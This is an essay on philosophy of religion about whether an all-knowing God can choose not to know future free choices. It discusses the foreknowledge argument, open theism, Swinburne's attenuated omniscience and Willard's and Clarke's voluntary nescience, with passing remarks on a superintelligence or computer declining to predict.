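# Whether an all-knowing agent can coherently choose not to know the future

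## What choosing not to know could mean

Some Christian philosophers and theologians hold that God limits his own knowledge of the future so that people can be free. Critics reply that an all-knowing being cannot choose to be ignorant, or could not stay that way. The same puzzle applies to any agent that knows a great deal. It could come up for a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than people, if it refused to forecast what particular people will do.

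An employer has offered Jones a post abroad, and tomorrow he will accept it or refuse it. On the view at issue, God knows everything and yet has chosen not to know which Jones will do. "Chosen not to know" could describe several different acts, and we need some definitions to distinguish them.

### Omniscience, contingency and freedom

On the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*, a being is omniscient if and only if it knows every true proposition. A being is infallible if it cannot hold a false belief, and essentially omniscient if it could not have failed to be omniscient. Essential omniscience guarantees infallibility, but an infallible being might still not know some truths. A God who declines to know about Jones could be infallible because he would have no belief about Jones's answer, and therefore no false belief about it.

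Some authors restrict the definition of omniscience. Open theists hold that part of the future is still open and that God learns how it goes as it happens. They often define omniscience as knowing every truth that can be known, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Theism* explains. In 2008 the philosopher Bruce Langtry proposed a looser definition, on which God is omniscient if, for each truth, either he knows it or no defect or limitation in his own cognitive capacities stops him from knowing it. A God who could find out about Jones but chose not to would count as omniscient. So would a God who chose to know almost nothing, which suggests that Langtry has defined a capacity for knowledge rather than knowledge.

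A future contingent is an event that may or may not happen, given everything that has happened so far. Rhoda (2013), in *Open Theism and Other Models of Divine Providence*, calls the future "causally open" if history can continue in more than one way given the causally relevant past, the laws of nature, and whatever God himself contributes to events. More precisely, then, Jones's acceptance is a future contingent if he accepts in some of those continuations and not in others. A future contingent need not involve free will, since an event at the quantum level could be contingent in the same sense.

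Libertarian freedom is the ability to choose otherwise with the past and the laws of nature unchanged. Plantinga's *On Ockham's Way Out* (1986) states two conditions for it. Jones is free to accept or refuse the post only if he has the power to do either, and only if no laws or earlier conditions outside his control entail his answer. For compatibilists, Jones is free so long as he does what he wants to do, even if prior causes settled what he would want. They can accept with little difficulty that God knows everything about tomorrow, so the debate is among people who think Jones needs libertarian freedom.

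### The foreknowledge argument

The main motive for limiting God's knowledge is an argument that if God already infallibly believes what Jones will do, Jones cannot do otherwise. The worry is old. Early in the sixth century Boethius, in *Consolation of Philosophy, Book 5 Prose 3*, confessed to finding a "hopeless conflict" between God's foreknowledge and free will. Nelson Pike gave the argument its modern form in 1965, in a paper about a man named Jones who mows his lawn, and William Hasker later ran it on a man named Clarence and a cheese omelet. The version below adapts the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004). Suppose that Jones will in fact accept. (If he will refuse, swap the words.)

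1. Yesterday God infallibly believed that Jones will accept the post. (Infallible foreknowledge)
2. Nobody can now do anything about what has already happened. (The fixed past)
3. So nobody can now do anything about God's having believed yesterday that Jones will accept. (From 1 and 2)
4. Necessarily, if God believed yesterday that Jones will accept, then Jones will accept. (The meaning of "infallibly")
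5. If nobody can now do anything about one fact, and that fact entails another, then nobody can now do anything about the other. (Transfer)
6. So nobody, Jones included, can now do anything about his accepting. He cannot do otherwise. (From 3, 4 and 5)
7. A person who cannot do otherwise does not act freely. (Alternatives)
8. So Jones will not accept freely. (From 6 and 7)

In *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion*, Pendergraft reconstructs Pike's argument by elimination. Jones could refuse only if he had the power to make God's belief false, to bring it about that God had believed something else, or to bring it about that God had never existed. Pike thought that nobody could have any of these powers.

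A bad argument that looks very like this one moves from "necessarily, if God knows that Jones will accept, he will accept" to "if God knows that Jones will accept, he will necessarily accept". Thomas Aquinas noticed this mistake in the thirteenth century. If I see Socrates sitting, then he must be sitting, but it doesn't follow that he had to sit. The numbered argument does not contain this mistake, because its necessity comes from the past, which does seem to be beyond anyone's control.

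Infallibility is also essential. Suppose that Jones's friend Smith, who knows him well, predicted yesterday that Jones would accept, and was right. Jones could still have refused, and Smith would have been wrong. Pendergraft, drawing on Pike, contrasts Smith's belief, which happens to be true, with God's, which has to be true. Ordinary prediction, however accurate, doesn't limit Jones's options.

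Philosophers broadly agree that the argument is valid, so anyone who wants to say that Jones acts freely must reject a premise. Philosophers have tried rejecting nearly every one.

Boethius and Aquinas denied that God believed anything *yesterday*, on the grounds that God is outside time. This helps less than it seems to. Plantinga points out that if Jones is going to accept, it was already true eighty years ago that God timelessly knows it, and that truth about the past looks as fixed as any other.

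William of Ockham, in the fourteenth century, argued that some facts about the past are not yet settled. In 1900 it was settled that Caesar had died, but not that he had died 2,009 years before John Turk Saunders published a reply to Pike, since Saunders had yet to write it. Ockham's followers, Plantinga among them, put God's belief about Jones among the facts that are not yet settled, because if Jones were going to refuse, God would always have believed that he would refuse. But a belief God held yesterday seems as much a part of the past as an explosion last week, and it is hard to find a reason for treating it differently that doesn't come from wanting to escape the argument.

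Few people have attacked the transfer premise, though Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, may have rejected it. The premise about alternatives has drawn more objections since 1969, when Harry Frankfurt described cases like this one. A surgeon puts a device in a woman's brain that will force her to decide to commit a murder if she shows signs of deciding against it. She decides to commit it on her own, so the device never acts. Most people judge her responsible, although she apparently could not have done otherwise. If they're right, perhaps Jones can accept freely even though he can't refuse. One can also accept the whole argument and give up libertarian freedom, as the American theologian Jonathan Edwards did.

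Most newcomers will want to object at an earlier point that knowing something will happen doesn't make it happen. Todd, in *Foreknowledge requires determinism*, answers that the argument has no premise about causes, so the objector still has to say which premise is false. But he also thinks the objection has some merit, since it would be mysterious if a belief with no causal influence on Jones took away one of his options. In his view, infallible foreknowledge would be possible only if causes already in place determined what Jones will do. Those causes would take away Jones's freedom, and the foreknowledge would only be evidence of them.

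If Todd is right, God would not free Jones by choosing not to know what Jones will do, because whatever makes the answer available to God would already have settled it. Hunt (2009), in *What Does God Know?*, suggests taking the freest action you can imagine and adding an infallible foreknower. He finds it "utterly implausible" that this addition alone could make the action unfree. On that view, God's choosing not to know would not make Jones any freer.

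Hunt notes that the vast majority of Christian philosophers, past and present, have rejected the argument, and he thinks the many ways to attack it favor foreknowledge. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on omniscience says none of these attacks is entirely convincing. It also says that perhaps the most widely accepted response in recent years has been to accept the argument and give up God's knowledge of future free actions. The argument is at least strong enough that a believer who wants Jones to have libertarian freedom might reasonably look for an account of God in which God doesn't know what Jones will say.

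### Why God might not know

That is what open theists offer. The movement is named after *The Openness of God*, a book that Hasker and four others published in 1994. The book was so controversial that in 2003 the Evangelical Theological Society considered expelling two of its contributors. Hunt, a critic, finds that open theists give three different explanations of why God doesn't know Jones's answer.

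The most radical reading is that there is no truth yet about whether Jones will accept. Nothing makes "Jones will accept" true until he answers, so God can be fully omniscient without knowing it, because he still knows every truth there is. Hunt compares this to failing to know the prime numbers between 13 and 17, of which there are none.

Hunt thinks this view gives up too much. Either Jones will accept or he won't, and someone who bets today that he will accept, and sees him accept, was right. An open theist can weaken the logical part of this objection. Rhoda, Gregory Boyd and Thomas Belt have defended a reading of "will" on which "Jones will accept" means that his accepting is already inevitable. If neither outcome is inevitable, "Jones will accept" and "Jones will refuse" are both false, and no law of logic has to be given up. The bet is harder to explain away, since nobody who bets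 that Jones will accept means that his acceptance is inevitable.

Hasker explains this by saying that there is a truth about what Jones will do, but nobody can know it. A lucky guess can be true without being knowledge, and if nothing yet settles what Jones will do, it is hard to see what could make God's belief more than a guess, let alone infallible. Hunt objects that a God who misses any truth, for whatever reason, is not omniscient. He grants that this may not be so serious. Most theists don't think less of God's power because he can't do what is logically impossible, and they might view his inability to know what is logically unknowable the same way.

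The last explanation is that there is a truth God could know, but he refrains from knowing it. Hunt attributes this view, called voluntary nescience, to Dallas Willard. It is the only one of the three on which God chooses to be ignorant of a fact he could know. Hunt says that it too abandons omniscience, though he again sees a possible parallel with power, since nobody thinks God less powerful for not using all the power he has. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because omnipotence is an ability, which God would keep even if he didn't use it, while omniscience, on the standard definition, requires actually knowing every truth.

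Rhoda's definition of open theism excludes Willard's view, which Hunt counts as a form of open theism. Rhoda takes open theists to believe that God has the greatest possible knowledge, which implies that God knows everything he can know.

### Four acts that go by one name

With this in hand it is possible to say what God might have done about Jones.

God might have chosen not to know the future by making a world in which there is nothing to know, because nothing settles Jones's answer before Jones gives it. Boyd understands God's ignorance this way, as do Swinburne (2017), in *In Defence of Open Theism*, and the physicist and priest John Polkinghorne, though their views differ. On this view, God chooses what to create, and his ignorance is a consequence. Hunt replies to Boyd that many traditional Christians agree that God made a world with free choices in it and still think he foreknows them.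 That seems right as far as it goes. Making an unsettled world leaves God ignorant only if there is no truth yet about unsettled choices, or if nobody can know it, and that needs a separate argument.

Choosing not to know could mean that God doesn't look. The answer about Jones is available to him, but he leaves it alone, like someone who holds a sealed letter and doesn't open it. Willard conceives of God this way.

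God might choose to forget. Last year he knew that Jones would accept, and now he no longer knows it. The nearest thing in Christian theology is kenosis, a divine person's voluntary emptying of himself. On "kenotic" accounts of the Incarnation, Christ gave up some of his divine attributes when he became human. But forgetting doesn't answer the foreknowledge argument. If the past is fixed, then so is God's belief last year that Jones would accept, whether or not God can now recall it.

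God might instead keep what he knows from the part of his mind that makes decisions. He might know that Jones will accept, for example, but not use that knowledge when deciding what to promise Jones or whether to warn him. Philosophers similarly distinguish occurrent knowledge, which a person currently has in mind, from dispositional knowledge, which a person has without thinking of it, like an old telephone number. In a 1995 paper, Hunt argued that God's foreknowledge might be dispositional, and that this might reconcile it with human freedom. The encyclopedia's entry on omniscience expresses doubt that a mind able to know everything could be unaware of any of it. People can also usually recall dispositional knowledge, so God would have to make sure that his knowledge stayed out of the decision.

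Even if forgetting doesn't help Jones's freedom, and setting the knowledge aside may not, God could have reason to do either for the sake of honesty. Suppose God tells Jones, "If you refuse, I will find you work here." John Sanders, another open theist, asks how such a promise can be genuine when God already knows that he will never have to keep it. Hunt thinks the promise is not a lie, because the conditional is true, and Jones needs to hear it because he may weigh it when he decides. Someone who agrees with Sanders has a reason to want God to forget what he knows or set it aside when he makes the promise, even if Jones would be fully free either way.

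A machine could also avoid knowing something by not computing it. Aquinas held that God does not work out what he knows by reasoning from premises, so on his account God has no calculation to skip. A computer, however, might store every letter that Jones has written and never run the program that would estimate his answer. If it did run the program, it would get a probability, which would put it in Smith's position rather than God's.

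## Creating people whose choices cannot be foreknown

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued since 1977 that God is responsible for his own ignorance of our choices. On his view, God created Jones with libertarian freedom, and nobody, including God, can know for certain beforehand what a free person will choose. God therefore did not turn away from any fact about Jones that God could have known.

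### Why nobody could know

In *The Coherence of Theism*, Swinburne (1993) starts from the standard definition of omniscience and asks what it would take for God to know today that Jones will accept the post tomorrow.

1. To know that Jones will accept, God must believe it, the belief must be true, and God must be justified in holding it.
2. If Jones is free, nothing that has happened so far settles his answer. Tomorrow he will be able to make God's belief true or false.
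3. Jones will not be able to change what God believed today, because nobody can bring about the past.
4. So if God believes today that Jones will accept, Jones can make that belief false.
5. There are a great many free people making a great many free choices. God could be right about all of them only if nobody ever happened to prove him wrong, which would be a fortunate coincidence.
6. Theists do not believe in a God who is omniscient by good fortune.

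The foreknowledge argument uses much the same material to argue that God's belief threatens Jones's freedom, rather than the reverse. Pike would object to step 4, because he thinks the truth of God's beliefs is part of the meaning of "God". Swinburne replies that Jones could then bring it about that whoever held the belief was not God. He doubts that any theist wants Jones to have that power.

Step 3 is the most open to challenge. If Jones's answer tomorrow could cause God's belief today, it would not be luck that the two match. God's knowledge of the past seems to work that way. God's belief about what Jones did yesterday depends on what Jones did, and nobody thinks this takes away Jones's freedom. For God to know the future in the same way, an effect would have to come before its cause.

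In his 2017 article, Swinburne argues that it is logically impossible for a later event to cause an earlier one. He assumes that a strong enough agent could always make a difference to what happens next, and he considers anyone who denies this a fatalist. Suppose that Jones's acceptance tomorrow causes God's belief today. Until Jones accepts, someone powerful enough could still stop him, so his acceptance is not yet settled. Swinburne holds that an event can't settle another until it is settled itself, and by the time Jones has accepted, God's belief is in the past. Adding intermediate causes doesn't help, because somewhere in the chain a later event would have to cause an earlier one directly.

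A believer in backward causation can resist this argument. The fact that someone could stop Jones shows only that God would have believed something else all along if they did. It doesn't show that Jones's acceptance has no effect on the past if nobody stops him. The principle that only settled events can settle others comes close to assuming that causes can't come after their effects, which is what Swinburne wants to prove. Still, he notes that almost all philosophers find it obvious that the past is fixed, and a theist who makes an exception for God's beliefs ought to have an independent reason for it.

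Swinburne also rejects two popular ways around the problem. One is Boethius's timeless God. Swinburne thinks an agent has to act at a time to bring something about at that time, so a timeless God couldn't create the world or interact with it. The other is the view that there is no truth yet about what Jones will do, which he rejects for much the same reason as Hunt. He therefore holds that there is already a truth about Jones's answer and that God doesn't know it.

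### What is left of omniscience

Swinburne therefore redefines omniscience on the model of omnipotence, which theologians have long limited to what is logically possible. In his "attenuated" sense, a person is omniscient at a given time if he knows every truth about that time and earlier times, and every truth about later times that is logically necessary or that he has overriding reason to make true. He need not know truths that he could not even entertain. For example, a person can know on 2 October that it is *now* 2 October, but Swinburne thinks that nobody can know that same truth on 3 October.

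This definition leaves out much more than free human choices. The sun's rising tomorrow is not logically necessary, so God knows it will rise only if he has overriding reason to make it rise. Swinburne seems willing to accept this. His God can change the laws of nature or abolish the universe, so what is physically necessary today may not be tomorrow. In the preface he explains that he revised the 1977 account partly because God does not normally "bind the future". In general, God controls the future without yet knowing it, though he does know the past, which he can't change.

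That makes God's own choices at least as important as ours. Swinburne calls an agent perfectly free if nothing causally influences its choices. Jones isn't perfectly free, because his habits and desires influence him. But if nothing in the past influences what God will choose, then nothing in the past could justify a belief about it, unless the later choice could cause the earlier belief. So although Swinburne only doubts that an omniscient person and free human beings could coexist, he says one person definitely cannot be both omniscient, in the standard sense, and perfectly free.

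On Swinburne's account, God can know in advance what he will do when he has overriding reason to do it, because he always takes the best action when there is one. Often there is no single best action. It might be good for God to choose one nation to help the others, and equally good whether he chooses Israel or Moab. In other cases there might be an endless series of options, each better than the last. In both kinds of case, God can't know what he will choose until he chooses.

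Fouts (1993), in *Divine Self-Limitation in Swinburne's Doctrine of Omniscience*, objects that God's nature and will surely affect what God does. Swinburne's God is free of irrational influences, which ought to make him easier to predict than Jones. Given his purposes and the state of the world, God could sometimes make justified predictions about his own actions without being any less free. Fouts was writing about the 1977 edition, and the later definition accommodates at least part of the objection, since it includes God's knowledge of what he has overriding reason to do. But God's rationality doesn't help predict his choice between Israel and Moab, because he has no more reason to choose one than the other.

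Fouts concludes that Swinburne's account of divine self-limitation contradicts itself. The word "self-limitation" is certainly odd when applied to God's own choices. If nobody can be perfectly free and also know everything he will do, then God never had both and never gave one of them up. He does seem to have some control over how much of his own future is open. Swinburne thinks that a perfectly good God keeps his promises, so by promising to do something God would presumably come to know that he will do it. But a God who doesn't promise is putting off a decision rather than ignoring one he has already made.

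Swinburne's restriction also creates a problem for his argument that God exists. In *The Existence of God* he argues that God probably exists, partly on the grounds that an infinitely powerful, knowing and free person is a very simple hypothesis. Gwiazda (2009), in *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite*, points out that Swinburne calls God omniscient and perfectly free in that book, but says in *The Coherence of Theism* that nobody can be both. The two books are consistent if "omniscient" has its attenuated sense in *The Existence of God*, but then God's knowledge is no longer infinite, and it is unclear why the hypothesis is so simple.

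Swinburne had already replied in a 1988 footnote, which Gwiazda quotes. He wrote that the other divine attributes force the restriction "upon us", but that God is still the simplest kind of person there could be because all of God's attributes follow from one, almightiness. Gwiazda takes the footnote as a sign that Swinburne saw the problem. He also doubts that "as much power as logic allows" is a simple amount, since it seems easy to invent logical constraints that would leave a person with any amount of power.

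Swinburne's reply works better for our choices than for God's. God's ignorance of what Jones will do depends on God having made Jones, so a hypothesis about what God is like needn't mention this ignorance. But God would be ignorant of his own future choices even if he had created nothing.

### How much God can predict

God takes on less ignorance by creating people than one might expect. Swinburne thinks that people know little, act from habit, and mostly do what they want unless they see a reason not to, so we can predict most of what they do and God can predict "almost all" of it. In the 2017 article he adds that it is psychologically implausible that every intentional action is free, and that no Christian doctrine says so. If Jones has wanted to live abroad since he was ten, God can be nearly certain that he will accept, though how much ignorance this leaves God with is a separate question.

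John Martin Fischer, whose book Swinburne was discussing in that article, wanted to get from near certainty to certainty. Suppose the evidence makes it 99.99 percent probable that Jones will accept. A person with that evidence could know that he will. God has the same evidence and also knows that he is essentially omniscient, so perhaps he can "bootstrap" his way to infallible knowledge. Swinburne answers that God can't know what it is logically impossible for anyone to know. A more basic problem is that in one case in 10,000, Jones refuses even though God's evidence beforehand is exactly the same. Knowing that he is infallible would help God only if something stopped him from believing in that case that Jones will accept, and Fischer doesn't seem to explain what would.

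God's predictions also raise a question for Swinburne, who restricted omniscience because of the risk that people could make God's beliefs false. If God believes outright that Jones will accept, Jones can make that belief false by refusing. God could avoid this risk by holding only beliefs about probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. J. Mawson recommends this view, on which God knows how probable each outcome is but suspends judgment about what will actually happen.

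### Polkinghorne and Peacocke

Some scientists who became theologians reached a similar position from physics. John Polkinghorne distinguishes *absolute* omniscience, which is knowing everything that will ever be there to know, from *current* omniscience, which is knowing everything there is to know now. He attributes only current omniscience to God. Oord, in *Polkinghorne's Open and Relational Path*, traces this to Polkinghorne's career in particle physics. Polkinghorne took the unpredictability physicists find in nature as evidence that the future really is open, because he thought what we can and can't know is a reliable guide to how things are.

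Polkinghorne calls the difference between the two kinds of omniscience a "kenosis of divine knowledge", alongside the kenosis of power he also finds in creation, because God chose to make a world in which new things really come about and, in making it, "condescended" to engage with time. Polkinghorne thinks that God is eternal in some respects and temporal in others, so taking part in time was something God did. But he also says that the future is "not yet there to be known". If so, a God who had stayed out of time wouldn't have known it either, and it's hard to see what knowledge God emptied himself of.

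In *Science and God the Creator* (1993), the biochemist and Anglican priest Arthur Peacocke proposes that God has a "self-limited" omniscience because he made a world containing systems whose future states even he can't know. Peacocke's main example is quantum events, and he adds human free will and certain "nonlinear" systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Physics gives a probability that a radium atom will decay in the next hour, for instance, but Peacocke says that one could not truly say beforehand whether it will. In his view, God still knows all the probabilities, so he can know and influence the general direction of events.

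*The Dialogue Between Religion and Science* (Reich, 2000) describes an exchange between the systematic theologian John Jefferson Davis and Peacocke. Davis objected that quantum physics gives no reason to abandon "maximal divine omniscience", and he took omniscience to mean knowing everything that could conceivably be known. Peacocke replied with Swinburne's definition, knowing whatever it is logically possible to know. He argued that because probabilities govern quantum events, it is logically impossible to know a particular outcome in advance.

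Davis seems to have the stronger argument. On the usual interpretation, quantum theory implies that nobody can work out from the present state of the atom whether it will decay. It doesn't follow that nobody can know, unless God knows the future only by working it out from the present, which Aquinas, for one, denied. Peacocke's argument therefore also needs his claim that the future does not exist in any sense, even for God, who creates each instant as it comes. That is a view about time, which one could hold without knowing any quantum physics.

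Nonlinear systems support Peacocke's argument even less, because chaotic systems in classical physics are fully deterministic. We can't predict the weather a year from now because we can't measure today's weather exactly, and God wouldn't have that problem. It's also unclear what chance has to do with freedom. If a random event in Jones's brain tipped him toward accepting, his answer would be unpredictable, but that wouldn't make it his choice.

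Evangelical open theists make the same argument but rely less on physics. Pinnock (2003), in *Open Theism*, denies that God has "limited" foreknowledge, because God knows everything that can be known. He also says that creating free people "limits what God can know". Both statements can be true if creating free people reduces what there is to know and God still knows all of it. Pinnock's main evidence is biblical passages in which God changes his mind or seems surprised. Swinburne cites one in which God tells Jeremiah that "it may be" that the people of Judah will listen. Pinnock credits Boyd with reviving a case of this kind made in the nineteenth century by the Methodist Lorenzo McCabe, who wrote *Divine Nescience of Future Contingencies a Necessity*. If McCabe was right that this ignorance is a necessity, then God's only choice was whether there would be any future contingencies.

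### Whether God has chosen not to know

In *Was Jesus God?*, Swinburne writes that God is "himself responsible" for the limits on his knowledge of how we will act. Catholic Culture's *Richard Swinburne and God’s Timelessness* quotes this passage critically. According to Swinburne, God didn't have to create free people, and he can end these limits at any moment by taking their freedom away.

If God creates people whose choices cannot be foreknown, God is responsible for not knowing what they will choose in the way that two friends who agree to toss a coin are responsible for not knowing who will drive home. The friends could have decided who would drive, but they chose a procedure that leaves it open. Still, it would be strange to say that they are refusing to know.

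Swinburne's God could end the limit tonight by taking away Jones's freedom and arranging for causes to determine Jones's answer. He could then know that Jones will accept, provided that he also meant to leave those causes alone. But he still wouldn't know what Jones would have said if he had been free, and nothing he could do tonight would tell him. Opening a sealed letter is different, because it reveals words that were there all along.

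Swinburne also puts freedom and ignorance in a different order from Willard. Willard's God is supposed to leave Jones free by not looking at what he will do, whereas Swinburne's God makes Jones free and therefore can't know what he will choose. God needn't want this ignorance, just as a couple can decide to have a baby, knowing and accepting that they will lose sleep, without aiming to lose sleep.

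So in Swinburne's case "choosing not to know" is a misleading name for choosing to create free people, which is why Hunt's reply to Boyd applies here as well. Molina and Swinburne agree that God chose to create free people, but Molina also believed that God knows everything they will do. They disagree about whether anyone can know a free choice in advance, and calling God's ignorance a self-limitation doesn't bear on that. If Swinburne's argument from backward causation fails, God could create free people without becoming ignorant of anything.

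Self-limitation does help with a different worry, that a God who doesn't know the future is defective. Swinburne says a person is no less worthy of worship if he limits his knowledge so that his creatures can determine their own destiny. That seems right if the limit exists at all. Still, people can agree about the limits and disagree about whether God chose them. Ian Barbour, a physicist and theologian, shared Peacocke's view that even God can't know the future of an open-ended world, but in *Remembering Arthur Peacocke* (2008) he lists among their differences whether the limits on God's power are voluntary or necessary.

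The writers who talk most about self-limited knowledge, such as Peacocke, need the idea least. If there is no truth yet about whether the atom will decay, Peacocke's God is omniscient on the standard definition. Swinburne's God, by contrast, does not know some truths, since there is already a truth about Jones's answer.

Saying that God knows every *knowable* truth may not be a stable position either. *From restricted to full omniscience* (2010) argues that, given some uncontroversial further claims, a being who knows all knowable truths, and whose knowledge is closed under logic, must know all truths. Swinburne's official definition is less exposed to this argument because it specifies which truths God knows without using the word "knowable". But anyone who defends Swinburne's God by saying that he knows whatever can be known will have to answer the argument.

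### If earlier causes determine what people choose

A compatibilist might think that earlier causes determine everything Jones does, including his free choices. On this view, making Jones free doesn't make his answer any harder for God to know, because the answer follows from causes God already knows. Swinburne points out that theists are entitled to deny libertarian freedom, and that a significant number have.

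Denying human free will doesn't automatically restore God's full foreknowledge. On Swinburne's 1993 definition, God can be certain that Jones will accept only if God is certain that he won't himself intervene to change the causes. He can be certain of that only if he has overriding reason not to intervene. In the 2017 article, Swinburne says that omniscience would still need some restriction without human free will, because God's own choices are still open. A determinist who wants God to know everything would have to say that God's choices are settled too, perhaps because there is always a single best thing for him to do. Swinburne denies this, and he doesn't think there is a best possible world.

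Even if God has decided to leave the causes alone, a determinist might want him not to know what Jones will say, perhaps so that God can sincerely promise Jones work at home if Jones refuses. Creating Jones can't make God ignorant of the answer, because everything he needs to work it out is already available to him. He would have to refrain from looking at that information or from drawing the conclusion, which is much closer to what Willard had in mind.

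## Declining to look at what could be known

On Swinburne's account, nobody could know today what Jones will do, so there is nothing for God to decline to know. Defenders of voluntary nescience think there is a truth about what Jones will do that God could know but chooses not to know until Jones has decided. Willard, an American philosopher, took this view in *The Divine Conspiracy*, and Hunt explains the motive for it. If God knew today what Jones will do, that would settle the matter before Jones decided, and God may think it important that Jones really has both options.

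The view has some attractions. "Jones will accept" can be true or false today, so the view requires no change to logic. Nothing outside God limits what he can know. God can learn things, which fits passages such as the one in Genesis where God stops Abraham from sacrificing Isaac and says, "Now I know that you fear God." Unlike the God of most open theists, Willard's God could look at a particular future event whenever he wanted a prophet to announce it.

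Voluntary nescience is easily confused with similar views. Salt (2022), in the master's thesis *God's Foreknowledge*, contrasts it with the "involuntary nescience" of Hasker, who thinks that God can't know truths about future free choices. Salt classifies the 1977 edition of Swinburne's *The Coherence of Theism* as voluntary nescience, on the grounds that God once could know the future and gave this up. But Swinburne's God never declined to know a knowable fact about a free person.

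### Clarke's argument from omnipotence

Willard was not the first to think that God leaves some things unknown. Adam Clarke, a British Methodist of the early nineteenth century, defended the idea in a commentary on the Bible. In Clarke's note on *Acts 2:47*, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Omnipotence is the power to do all things.
2. God does not do all the things he can do. He could destroy the solar system, for example, and he doesn't.
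3. God is no less omnipotent for that.
4. Omniscience, likewise, is the power to know all things.
5. God is as free in using his power to know as he is in using his power to act.
6. So God can leave some things unknown and be no less omniscient.

Clarke expected people to accuse him of denying God's omniscience. He answered that he denied it no more than he denied God's omnipotence, and that God is "not obliged" to know all that he can know.

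Everything depends on step 4. Someone who could read every book in the library, and has read none of them, is not well read. Richard Watson, in *Theological Institutes*, replied that omniscience is a state and not a capacity. Watson, another Methodist, connected God's omniscience with his being everywhere. If nothing can keep God out, not even the minds of intelligent beings, then everything lies open to him. On this picture God does not go and find things out, so there is no finding out for him to skip. (Watson also thought that God would have to know something about a fact in order to refuse to know it, which is a separate problem.)

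Charles Hodge, an American Presbyterian, was harsher. In a passage on SermonIndex, a sermon website, he objects that Clarke's God "wills not to be God". He argues that God's will cannot limit his knowledge, because his knowledge does not rest on his will. That doesn't follow. We can't choose what we see when we look out of a window, so our eyesight doesn't rest on our will either, but we can still close our eyes. Hodge needs the further claim that God has no similar way to shut out knowledge, which is more or less Watson's point.

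Hodge also makes an exception for God's knowledge of his own decrees, which he agrees rests on God's will. This is a large exception, because Hodge thinks God has decreed everything that happens. If God knows that Jones will accept because God decreed it, he could have avoided knowing it by not decreeing it. But he would then have declined to decide whether Jones accepts, which is different from declining to look at what could be known.

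Clarke had another argument, which is hard to reconcile with the one from omnipotence. He says that God has made some things certain and left others to "the will of intelligent beings", because otherwise God would be the only real agent in the world and the author of every sin. If God has made Jones's answer contingent, Clarke says, then God *cannot* know it as absolutely certain. But in that case God isn't holding back a power to know it.

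The argument also proves less than Clarke wanted. By "absolutely certain" he means something that must happen, so he has shown only that God can't know that Jones *must* accept, and God could still know that Jones *will*. Clarke quotes a writer named Bird who draws this distinction with the example of someone who sees a man walking and the sun shining at the same moment, and who sees that only the walking is voluntary. Clarke calls this a good argument but prefers his own. He also says that past, present and future exist for God in one eternal "Now". If so, Jones's acceptance is already present to God, and it is hard to say what not knowing it would mean.

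### Knowing everything by nature

Most theists who call God omniscient think he is essentially so, meaning that he could not have failed to be omniscient. This is a problem for Willard regardless of how power and knowledge compare. God can decline to know a truth only if it is possible for there to be a truth he doesn't know. If he is essentially omniscient, this is impossible, and he cannot bring it about any more than an essentially good being can choose to be cruel.

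Alan Rhoda's *Generic open theism and some varieties thereof* (2008) sets out a core that every open theist must accept. Willard's view conflicts with that core, which includes the claim that God knows whatever he can know. Rhoda's short book *Open Theism* (2024) calls this claim a "strong presumption", which sounds more permissive. But Rhoda still asks for a principled reason why knowledge of the future isn't available to God, and on Willard's view it is available.

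Willard could reply that God essentially has the *ability* to know every truth, but knows every truth only if he wants to. This reply is not contradictory, but it is hard to confine to the future. If leaving that ability unused takes nothing away from God, he could also choose not to know what Jones did last week, or whether Jones is in pain now. Clarke's argument would support that just as well. Hunt observes that open theists accept that God knows everything about the past and present even though, by their own standards, the Bible doesn't clearly say so. He suspects that they find ignorance of any detail unworthy of God. Anyone who feels that way about the present needs to explain why the future is different. They could answer that Jones needs to be free, but that would show only that God has an excellent reason for being less than omniscient.

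Willard's God is not omniscient on the standard definition. He also fails Hasker's weaker definition, on which God must know every truth that it is logically possible for him to know at the time, because he could know Jones's answer and doesn't. He does meet Swinburne's attenuated definition, but only because it leaves out free choices, which Swinburne thought nobody could know in advance. He also meets Langtry's definition, which concerns only God's capacities. This gives Clarke what he wanted, but it also counts a God who knows almost nothing as omniscient.

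Tuggy is an open theist, but in *Three Roads to Open Theism* (2007) he thinks it is a mistake to adjust the definition of omniscience. He says that if a philosopher defined an omnipresent being as one that is everywhere except where it's logically impossible for anything to be, we would take that philosopher to be denying that God is everywhere. His target is Hasker, but the comparison counts more strongly against Willard, whose God resembles someone who could enter any room in a house but stays out of a few, which nobody would call being everywhere.

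Tuggy also repeats two objections that William Lane Craig, a defender of foreknowledge, made to Hasker. One is that it is hard to believe that an omniscient being fails to know a huge number of truths. The other is that it is hard to see what could make a statement true and yet unknowable. Willard avoids the second objection because he thinks these truths are knowable. Tuggy says that Hasker should admit that God is not all-knowing and add that nothing could be, so this doesn't count against God. But Willard can't say that nothing could be all-knowing, because on his view God could have known more than he does.

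### Whether looking away would help Jones

Perhaps Willard should drop the word "omniscient" and say that God gave up some knowledge for Jones's sake. Giving up that knowledge would be generous, provided that Jones benefits.

One reason to doubt that Jones would be free if God chose not to look is an argument for fatalism that doesn't involve God. It goes back to Aristotle, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version. It works like the foreknowledge argument, with a truth in place of God's belief. If Jones will accept, it was already true yesterday that he will, and nobody can now do anything about that, so he can't refuse, whether or not God looks. Open theists who deny that there are truths about future choices can reject the first step, but Willard can't, because his view requires such truths for God to decline to know.

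So Willard must say that Jones would be bound if God had *believed* yesterday that he will accept, but is not bound merely because this was true yesterday. That position is reasonable. The supposed fact that it was true yesterday that Jones will accept seems to be a roundabout way of describing tomorrow, whereas a belief God held yesterday would have been an actual state of God's mind then.

Craig and Hunt (2013) disagree with each other on this point in *Perils of the Open Road*. Craig thinks that the problem about God's foreknowledge reduces to the problem about truth. If he is right, God's choosing not to know does not help Jones, because the truth about what Jones will do remains. Hunt thinks that God's belief poses a separate problem, so removing the belief might at least remove that problem. But he also thinks that the belief was harmless, since it neither causes nor explains what Jones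 does. Willard needs Hunt to be right that the problems differ but wrong that God's belief is harmless.

Willard's reason for having God look away creates a difficulty for the claim that God *could* know what Jones will freely do. Willard holds that if God infallibly believed that Jones will accept, Jones would not accept freely. It follows that God can never know that Jones will *freely* accept, because his knowing it would make it false. If Jones does accept freely tomorrow, that is a truth God could not have known, as Hasker says. God could have known only that Jones will accept, and knowing that would have made Jones's acceptance unfree.

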